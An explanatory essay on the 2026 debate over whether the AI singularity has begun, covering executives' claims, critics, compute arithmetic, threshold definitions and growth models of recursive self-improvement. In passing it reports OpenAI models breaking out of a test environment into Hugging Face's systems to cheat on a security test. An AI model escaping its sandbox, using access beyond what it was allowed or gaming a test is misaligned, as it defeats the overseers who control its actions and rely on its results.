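# Has the AI Singularity Begun, or Does It Need Decades More Gains in Processor Speed?

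## What is claimed, and who disputes it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by machine intelligence becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Mathematicians discussed the idea from the 1950s on, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Most accounts of how it would happen rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. If that process sped up until years of advances happened within months, it would be an intelligence explosion.

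In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies said the singularity had begun. Many researchers disagree, for different reasons. Some think far more computing hardware must come first. Others think AI research will run short of computing power for its experiments. A third group thinks present systems lack abilities that no amount of hardware would supply.

### The statements of 2026

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". He repeated the claim on X on 22 July. Three days later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had been more cautious on 20 May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". *AI singularity explained* (Shivam)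 reports that he described the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, as a dress rehearsal for the singularity. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun this year.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in March that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had effectively arrived. AGI means a machine with human-level ability across all kinds of mental work. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The two positions are compatible, since a machine could match people without setting off runaway improvement.

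The evidence behind these statements varies. Musk's July post replied to a list of recent advances that included AI systems hacking outside computers and solutions to open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. On 22 November he went further and announced that "unequivocal super intelligence" had arrived, but he named no model and gave no evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had claimed that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the proof as unverified.

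Altman recalled that ten years ago he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it. Such a sense of acceleration proves little. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the stretch ahead looks impossibly steep and the stretch behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical point does not show that we are.

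Altman had set out his position more carefully in a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity". *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the essay's claim that "the takeoff has started". But the essay describes only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which Altman distinguished from a system that updates its own code fully autonomously. He expected the change to be gradual, with daily life going on much as before.

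Much of the attention in July came from an accident that OpenAI had just disclosed. During a security test, its models broke out of their closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson of the research firm Info-Tech replied that a singularity would also require an AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and that neither had happened (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

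Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered, "No, and nor does Altman." He pointed to Altman's own timetable, in which AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. His reply is good if "singularity" means that AI research already runs without people, but it has less force against the 2025 essay's weaker claim that a long process has begun. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Of the commentators whose answers Shivam collected, only James Barrat, who has written books about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman.

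Even sympathetic reporting stopped short of the strongest claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* lists research automation, original discoveries and unsettling autonomy as signs of an early intelligence explosion, but adds that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

### Training, computing power and self-improvement

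A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, computers pass huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The weights then stay fixed, and when somebody uses the model, computers pass the question through the network to produce an answer. Making the model smarter takes another training run. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter explain this in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) and say such a run needs tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous amounts of energy.

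Engineers count the calculation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. The total that a developer has available or uses is its compute. For a training run it is a simple product:

compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of full speed achieved

For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Processor speed, the number of operations one chip can perform per second, is only one factor in that total. A company that cannot get chips twice as fast can reach the same total by buying twice as many or running them for twice as long, provided that the chips exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine.

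Better algorithms can also substitute for better hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a training method that needs half the operations, the same 50,000 chips can finish the same training in half the time. In principle, AI could advance very quickly with no gain in processor speed, as long as people or AI systems kept finding better algorithms. People who think an intelligence explosion is near look mainly to software because a new algorithm can go into use within days, while a chip factory takes years to build.

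Recursive self-improvement can happen from one training run to the next, without a model rewriting itself while it runs. A model can write the code, prepare the data and analyse the experiments for the next run, and the resulting model can do the same work somewhat better. The process is "full" when no human takes part.

TechCentral (2026) put the question to two South African experts who both accept this as the test. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, says the singularity has started, mainly because he predicts that Claude will design and write the next Claude with human oversight only at the edges. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, would not confidently say so. TechCentral points out that a model can write most of a company's code without designing its successor, because designing one also requires decisions about architecture,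 training data and evaluation.

Jon Crowcroft of the University of Cambridge doubts that the loop is new. He told Live Science that people have always used tools to make better tools, and that programmers have used compilers, which translate their code for the machine, for as long as there has been computing. He grants that a time when AI systems bring about most improvements in AI is "slowly arriving". On his account, the thing to watch is people's share of the work and whether it is shrinking.

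### The case for waiting on hardware

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast is the best-known version of the view that the singularity is decades away. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity, when human and machine intelligence would merge, around 2045, which is still nineteen years away. He reached these dates by extrapolating how much computation a dollar would buy.

Other long forecasts have less to do with hardware than one might expect. Live Science cites a 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions by scientists, entrepreneurs and AI experts, some of whom saw a roughly even chance of human-level AI within a few decades. The article links the delay to breakthroughs that remain hypothetical and does not mention slow chips. The scientists who answered Altman and Musk in July hardly mentioned processor speed either.

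A newer argument from hardware is about spending. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the gains of the last few years came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, progress would slow when the spending did. This argument concerns how many chips companies can afford, and it would hold even if chips got no faster.

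### The case that experiments hold research back

AI researchers learn mostly by training a model in a new way, measuring the result and trying again. Each trial uses chips, so an AI company could run a thousand automated researchers and still have to delay testing most of their ideas until the shared machines were free. People who stress this compute bottleneck can accept that AI already writes excellent code and still doubt that runaway progress will follow.

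*METR Time Horizons* makes a related forecast. It analyzes data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and predicts that the unusually fast improvement on METR's tests will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. While that share is small, a developer can increase it tenfold without buying more chips, which is no longer possible once the share is large. This argument concerns computing for training more than computing for experiments, but limits on either imply that software cannot improve faster than hardware for long.

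The limited evidence from inside a leading company points the other way. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic in the autumn and saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

### The case that something else is missing

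Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, answered Musk's November post within hours. He wrote that the world supposedly has superintelligence but still has no car that can drive itself everywhere in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He added that robots cannot match what an eight-year-old does without any training. His comparison is partly about the physical world and partly about learning. If a teenager needs 20 hours to learn a skill that machines have not fully acquired after years of development, making the same machines faster may not solve the problem.

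The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains mainly that none of the executives has defined "singularity". He takes the word to mean a step beyond human-level AI, and he denies that AI has reached even human level. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AI would have to do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs that cite no invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. He also notes that people can still switch these systems off, and he doubts that a singularity will come this decade.

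LeCun and Marcus both judge AI by whether it equals or beats people at everything. Their examples are strong evidence against Musk's claim of superintelligence, but weaker evidence against the idea that AI has begun to speed up AI research, because a system could be very good at that one job and still be unable to drive a car or write a decent film.

Riemer and Peter object to the concept of self-improvement. They argue that a model's weights do not change in use, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They also say that a model does not hold goals, and that the surrounding software must feed them back in at every step. They reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could overtake people, since AI far exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

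Riemer and Peter are right about frozen weights, but an intelligence explosion depends on each model helping to build the next, and fixed weights within a generation do not prevent that. They partly concede this point. They accept that models generate training data and write code for their own improvement, but reply that humans still initiate every round. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the work humans do, which is measurable.

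The economist Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto also makes the point about goals. It is more relevant to whether people could lose control of AI than to how fast AI advances, because a system with no goals of its own could still do a great deal of research assigned to it.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says present systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what they learn as they work. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", The Week reports. An automated researcher with this handicap would have to relearn the state of each project from notes, and it is unclear how much that would slow it. Bostrom does not claim to know exactly where the threshold lies. He thinks people might cross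 it without noticing, just as somebody who falls into a black hole sees nothing special at the edge.

### Forecasts before and after November 2026

Experts agree more about how an intelligence explosion could happen than about when. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that in interviews from 2025, all but two of 25 AI researchers said that automating AI research could lead to one, and 20 of them rated this a severe and urgent risk. Saying that it could happen doesn't imply a date, and a researcher who expected it in 2045 might have given the same answer.

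The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gives specific years in its forecasts and has moved them both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that shift. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their estimates only slightly earlier.

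On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

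Their methods give a wider range of dates than the headline suggests. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September of that year. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the November figure was very unlikely under their model, and that even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an acceleration by then. Because of this failure, the model may need repair before anyone relies on its next date.

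Other readers of the METR report drew milder or stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. Mother Jones calls his view an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes.

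Later in November, OpenAI released its own figures, which showed its models' progress speeding up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's. Naam cites those figures, along with some from Google, against the short forecasts. He estimates that AI systems achieve an 80% success rate only on real research tasks that take up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are more than thirty times higher.

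## Choosing a threshold that can be checked

Lifland and colleagues defined the event whose date they were forecasting, but most people who announced or denied a singularity in 2026 did not, so it is hard to say what evidence would change their minds. Since the 1960s, writers have used "singularity" or the related term "intelligence explosion" for at least five different events, and checking for them would require different evidence.

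### Machines that surpass people, and machines that build machines

The oldest of these definitions comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) describes a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought such a machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

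Machines cross the superhuman threshold when they surpass the best people at every intellectual activity. If the best person still wins at one activity, machines have not crossed it, but no number of victories proves that they have. To test this in practice, somebody has to write a long list of tasks beforehand, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten, and find judges who do not know which work came from a machine.

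Three or four years earlier, Good (1962) had imagined an easier route. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that stage. The machine would only have to be good at designing computers, not better than everybody at everything, so the explosion would start at the full automation threshold, where an AI system can design and build its successor without human work.

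Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a similar condition. One trigger for stronger precautions is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic could reach that judgement without taking its researchers off the work. It would be more convincing to observe one complete generation in which the researchers stay out from the first design decision to the last evaluation, a log records every human intervention, and the new model is better than the old one.

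In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) describes the goal as a still more independent system, one that keeps improving itself with only computing resources, power and data from outside. He distinguishes this from several things that people already call self-improvement. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests algorithms, including some that help train its underlying language model. Klainerman says that none of these comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A headline that "AI improved itself"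 could be true of all three systems, even though people supplied the goals or the tests in each case.

### How much faster counts as faster

An acceleration threshold requires only that AI speed up progress to a stated multiple of its earlier rate, however much work people still do. Anthropic also has a threshold of this kind, which it has reworded since February. The February version set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this could mean either twice as much progress or twice as productive researchers, and said it meant progress. The two can differ because doubling research effort need not double progress.

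Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall AI capabilities advance at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

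The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. A year at double speed has to contain two years of ordinary progress, and AI progress multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple their compute and triple their algorithmic efficiency in a year, a ninefold gain altogether. At double speed the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81, and not 18. For any multiple *m*:

gain in one year = (ordinary yearly gain)^*m*

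Other writers mean much larger multiples. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress would be quite different if AI allowed "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which is 10 or 120 times the ordinary rate. If the ordinary gain were ninefold a year, ten times the rate would mean a gain of about 3.5-billion-fold in a year. An intelligence explosion that fit three years of progress into six months would be six times the ordinary rate. Two people who both say that AI research has "accelerated" may therefore mean rates that differ by a factor of sixty.

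METR's November estimate, that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, is almost exactly at the company's threshold, so the details of the wording matter. The words "or expect" allow a forecast to count. "Plausible" is a weak standard for deciding what caused the speed-up. The February wording gave outsiders a baseline in fixed calendar years, but the later wording includes a rate that Anthropic "would expect", which outsiders cannot look up. The change has some merit, though, because a company that measured itself only against 2018–2024 could cross the threshold just by buying far more chips.

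Anthropic's staff have found such thresholds hard to apply, even though they can see all the data. In February, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

"AI capabilities as a whole" also has no natural unit. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose a chess program improves steadily until it plays perfectly, and its strength, *I*, is measured on a scale where perfect play is 1. Nothing dramatic happens on that scale. But if the score is reported as 1/(1 − *I*), it rises from 10 at *I* = 0.9 to 1,000 at *I* = 0.999 and goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter doubts that this would be a real intelligence explosion. Anyone who claims that AI capabilities have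 doubled should have chosen the scale before seeing the results.

### Growing economies and bigger computers

The economic threshold is the point at which the growth rate of output or productivity keeps rising. Hutter quotes a history of growth by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argued that superhuman machines might cut the doubling time to a month or even a week.

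His history consists of a few great jumps between long periods of steadier growth. If output began to double every five years and stayed at that pace, the change would be the largest economic event in two centuries, but the growth rate would have risen only once. An observer would need to see several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last, to see that the rate keeps rising. At the present pace that could take decades, though the economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests that use earlier signs.

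Vernor Vinge would not have accepted growth alone as the threshold. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and says that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* contains both a vague definition of the singularity and a numerical one. He describes it as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly different. His date of 2045 comes from the numerical definition, because he expected the machine intelligence newly created in that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote the book. This is a capacity threshold, which computers cross when they reach a stated total of computing power.

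This threshold is the easiest of the five to check. The check multiplies an estimate of the computation one brain performs by the number of brains, then compares the result with the capacity of the world's chips. Hutter repeats Kurzweil's estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for one brain. Researchers would first need to agree on that figure. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, participants' estimates of how far computers fell short of a brain differed by a factor of about ten million.

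We would also learn the least from crossing a capacity threshold. Hutter argues that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence. Vinge made the same point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

### Exponential growth and a true singularity

In mathematics a singularity is stricter than any of these thresholds. Hutter defines it as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. He takes his illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

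2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If *t* is the time in years, the speed just after each doubling is 4/(4 − *t*) times the original. It is 8 times the original after three and a half years, and the formula has no finite value at four years. Ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time of two years follows 2^(*t*/2), so the speed would be about 3.4 times the original after three and a half years and 4 times after four. It would take forty years to pass a million times the original, and it would never become infinite.

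Seth observed that every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point, so the threshold has to come from something other than the curve. Very fast progress also does not prove that progress is accelerating. A ninefold gain in one year would astonish people in most industries, but if the previous year's gain was also ninefold, the rate of progress has not increased.

Shrinking doubling times show acceleration, but they do not guarantee a mathematical singularity. If successive doublings took 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a year and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but the total time would increase without limit, so the quantity would stay finite on every date. Hutter also expects the laws of physics to rule out infinite computing in finite time. When a model fitted to real data predicts infinity in a particular year, it is sensible to assume that the model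 will stop working before then.

### Vinge's test and its symptoms

Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This criterion has no number, and unpredictability depends on who is predicting, so it does not fit beside the five thresholds. But Vinge also described signs that people should see beforehand, and some of them can be scored.

He expected creative people to find the future harder to imagine. Science-fiction writers already "felt an opaque wall across the future", and he had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers when ordinary technology could produce any visible effect. This prediction is hard to score. A researcher could count how many years ahead novels are set, but literary fashion would explain a change at least as well.

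Vinge also expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work, until a small elite did everything productive and true technological unemployment arrived. Labour statistics can show this, but Vinge already saw it happening in 1993, with programs for algebra and computer-aided design, so the symptom has been present for 33 years. A score would be informative only if it showed automation moving into more skilled work faster than it used to.

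Another symptom was that radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. Vinge thought the delay had fallen from decades to about eighteen months during his career, though he added that he might just be losing his imagination with age. One could measure the time between a research paper and wide use of its idea. But the spread of the internet would shorten that time even if no singularity were approaching.

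He also predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace. Mentions of it are easy to count, but the count is nearly useless as a test because it rises whenever an executive announces a singularity, whether or not one has begun.

The most useful item on Vinge's list counts against his prediction of a singularity. He wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would become very powerful, but there would be no runaway progress. This prediction can be checked because Vinge gave a period and a cause, and chip performance is a matter of public record. He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

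Unpredictability itself could be tested with forecasts. Suppose many forecasters publish probabilities on hundreds of questions. If events they gave a 10 per cent chance began to happen 40 per cent of the time, and continued to do so after the forecasters corrected their methods, their models would be failing in roughly Vinge's sense. A single miss, such as the AI Futures Project's in November, is much weaker evidence, because a flaw in one model is a simpler explanation than a general loss of predictability.

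### What Altman's essay claims

Altman opens his 2025 essay by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", but he does not say that anybody has crossed any of the five thresholds. He writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence, and he mentions doing a decade of research in a year only as a hypothetical. He places robots that build other robots, and data centres that build other data centres, in the near future, and he names no total of computing power. He also disclaims full automation by calling present self-improvement "larval", which Fortune (2025) took to mean that researchers use AI to help them develop more capable AI.

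The remaining claim is the "larval" one, that existing tools help people make better tools. It is very likely true, but it would also be true of Crowcroft's compilers. To make it testable, Altman would need to say how much of the progress comes from the tools. He comes closest when he says that scientists report being two or three times as productive as before AI. That is hearsay, and it concerns researchers' productivity, which Anthropic later excluded as a reading of its own threshold.

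The essay does make predictions that anyone can check. Altman expected systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and thought robots that can do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. If these predictions came true, they would reflect well on his forecasting, but they would not show that research had become self-sustaining or that progress had sped up.

### Whether anybody would notice

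An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Klainerman takes Altman's metaphor to mean that AI has become capable of improving itself autonomously. If he is right, Altman's opening line contradicts his disclaimer. Altman may have meant only that nobody can now stop the process. But Hutter suggested in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable, because governments find it so hard to resist technology and market forces. He compared society to a spaceship that is near a black hole and could escape in principle but lacks the propulsion. If the claim that nobody can stop the process was as defensible in 2012 as in 2025, AI advances between those years can't be the evidence for it.

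Bostrom's comparison is more about how crossing a black hole's horizon feels than about what happens afterward. Somebody who falls past the horizon notices nothing special there, which is a good reason to distrust impressions, including the impression that nothing has changed. An astronaut who knows the black hole's mass and her distance from it can still calculate when she will cross. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the mass. The closest thing would be a measured relation between research effort and the progress it produces.

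Hutter questions whether anyone could notice an intelligence explosion at all. He imagines a society of software minds inside a computer that keeps getting faster. If their whole world speeds up with them, they notice no change, except that the universe outside seems to slow down if they can see it. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Eventually it might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that perhaps neither group would experience an intelligence explosion, and asks in what sense one would have happened.

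The argument is weaker against the thresholds that depend on speed. People in 2026 are observing from outside, and they can count the advances that arrive in a calendar year even if they don't understand them. The argument is a bigger problem for the superhuman threshold, because human judges may be unable to rank minds far above their own. Even then, they can often check results, just as a chess player who can't follow a program's strategy can still tell that she has lost.

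### Shifting definitions and tests that cannot fail

Altman's statement in July that we are "in the singularity" sounds like Good's event or Vinge's, but his essay supports only the weaker, larval claim. Anyone who announces the strong claim and then defends the weak one has changed the subject. Sceptics also change the subject, as when Klainerman moves from whether AI can sustain its own improvement to whether it could invent something like calculus or general relativity. The second question is a good one, but a system could train better successors for years without making such a discovery, and historians may need a long time to agree that one has occurred.

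Some tests cannot come out negative. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) proposes a formal metric and calculates an 83 per cent probability that general AI will come about. It assigns a starting probability of 50 per cent to each of nine abilities, among them learning, creativity and reasoning, then raises the figures to reflect seven achievements, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, and averages the nine results. Because all seven achievements are successes and an ability without any evidence stays at 50 per cent, the method would give a probability of 50 per cent even if AI had never achieved anything.

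Their formula, Bayes' theorem, is sound. In terms of odds it reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

A chess victory should change the odds of general AI only if it would be much less likely in a world where general AI never comes. We would expect good chess programs in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lara and colleagues cite the mathematician George Pólya's rule that confirming something nobody doubted adds virtually nothing, but they do not apply it to their own list. The same check works on the lists of AI feats that circulated in July. A solved mathematical problem or a break-in at another company's computers is evidence of an intelligence explosion only to the extent that it would be surprising without one.

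| Threshold | Observation that would show it crossed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | Machines beat the best people in blind comparisons on every task of a long list written beforehand | Counting victories in a few fields as victory in all |
| Full automation | A model designs, trains and evaluates a better successor, and a complete log shows no human research work | Counting code that a model wrote under human direction |
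| Acceleration | On a scale chosen in advance, progress runs at the stated multiple of its earlier rate, and AI is the main cause | Confusing researchers' productivity with progress, or crediting AI with the effect of more chips |
| Economic | Output or productivity doubles several times in a row, each time faster than the last | Taking a single jump in growth for a rate that keeps rising |
| Capacity | The world's computers pass a total based on a stated estimate for the brain | Treating raw calculation as intelligence |
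| Unpredictability (Vinge's separate criterion) | Good forecasters miss far more often than before in many fields, and go on missing after they correct their methods | Taking surprise, or one failed forecast, as proof |

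## When self-improving research runs away and when it fades

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, which Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow. Even if AI did all the research, each improvement could be so much harder to find than the last that progress slowed. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

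### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as an account of technology in general. Applied to AI, it reads:

increase in *A* per month = *c* × *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is software quality. In the simplest version, this is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* doubles when researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of performance. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is smaller, progress less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

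Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which makes the effect of β easier to see:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is 1 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. Most industries have avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from farming to semiconductors has required an ever larger research effort.

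Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then varies as *A*^(λ − β). Better software supplies more researchers, which pushes the rate up by the power λ, and it leaves harder problems, which pushes the rate down by the power β. The returns ratio compares them:

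*r* = λ ÷ β

The parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if *A* stands for efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, and he suggests calling the result a labour explosion. An AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound on self-improvement.

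### Two worked cases

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a University of Cambridge working paper on whether automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the working paper's central estimates as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.

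If *r* is instead 0.8 and β stays the same, λ − β is about −0.2, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Months needed for | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.8 |
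| First nine doublings together | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75.6 |
| All later doublings together | 1.7 | No finite total | No finite total |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. They take less than a year and a half if *r* is 1.39, and the infinitely many doublings after that would fit into about another seven weeks. If *r* is 0.8, the first nine take more than six years. A loop that "fades" therefore keeps improving the software, and a 512-fold gain in six years with no human researchers would still be remarkable. But the growth rate keeps falling, and software quality eventually rises only as about the fifth power of elapsed time.

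The figure of seventeen months can mean two things here. Chan and colleagues reach it by adding up nine doublings, after which progress runs a little over ten times as fast as at the start. On the same assumptions, *A* becomes infinite in the model after 19 months. If the 4.5-month doubling time describes only the starting rate, this happens after 16.65 months, because growth then speeds up during the first doubling, which takes about 3.9 months. Li and colleagues give both dates and call neither a forecast.

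### What the blow-up date means

Chan and colleagues treat the date when their model goes to infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes the infinity is real.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month without the predicted runaway growth.

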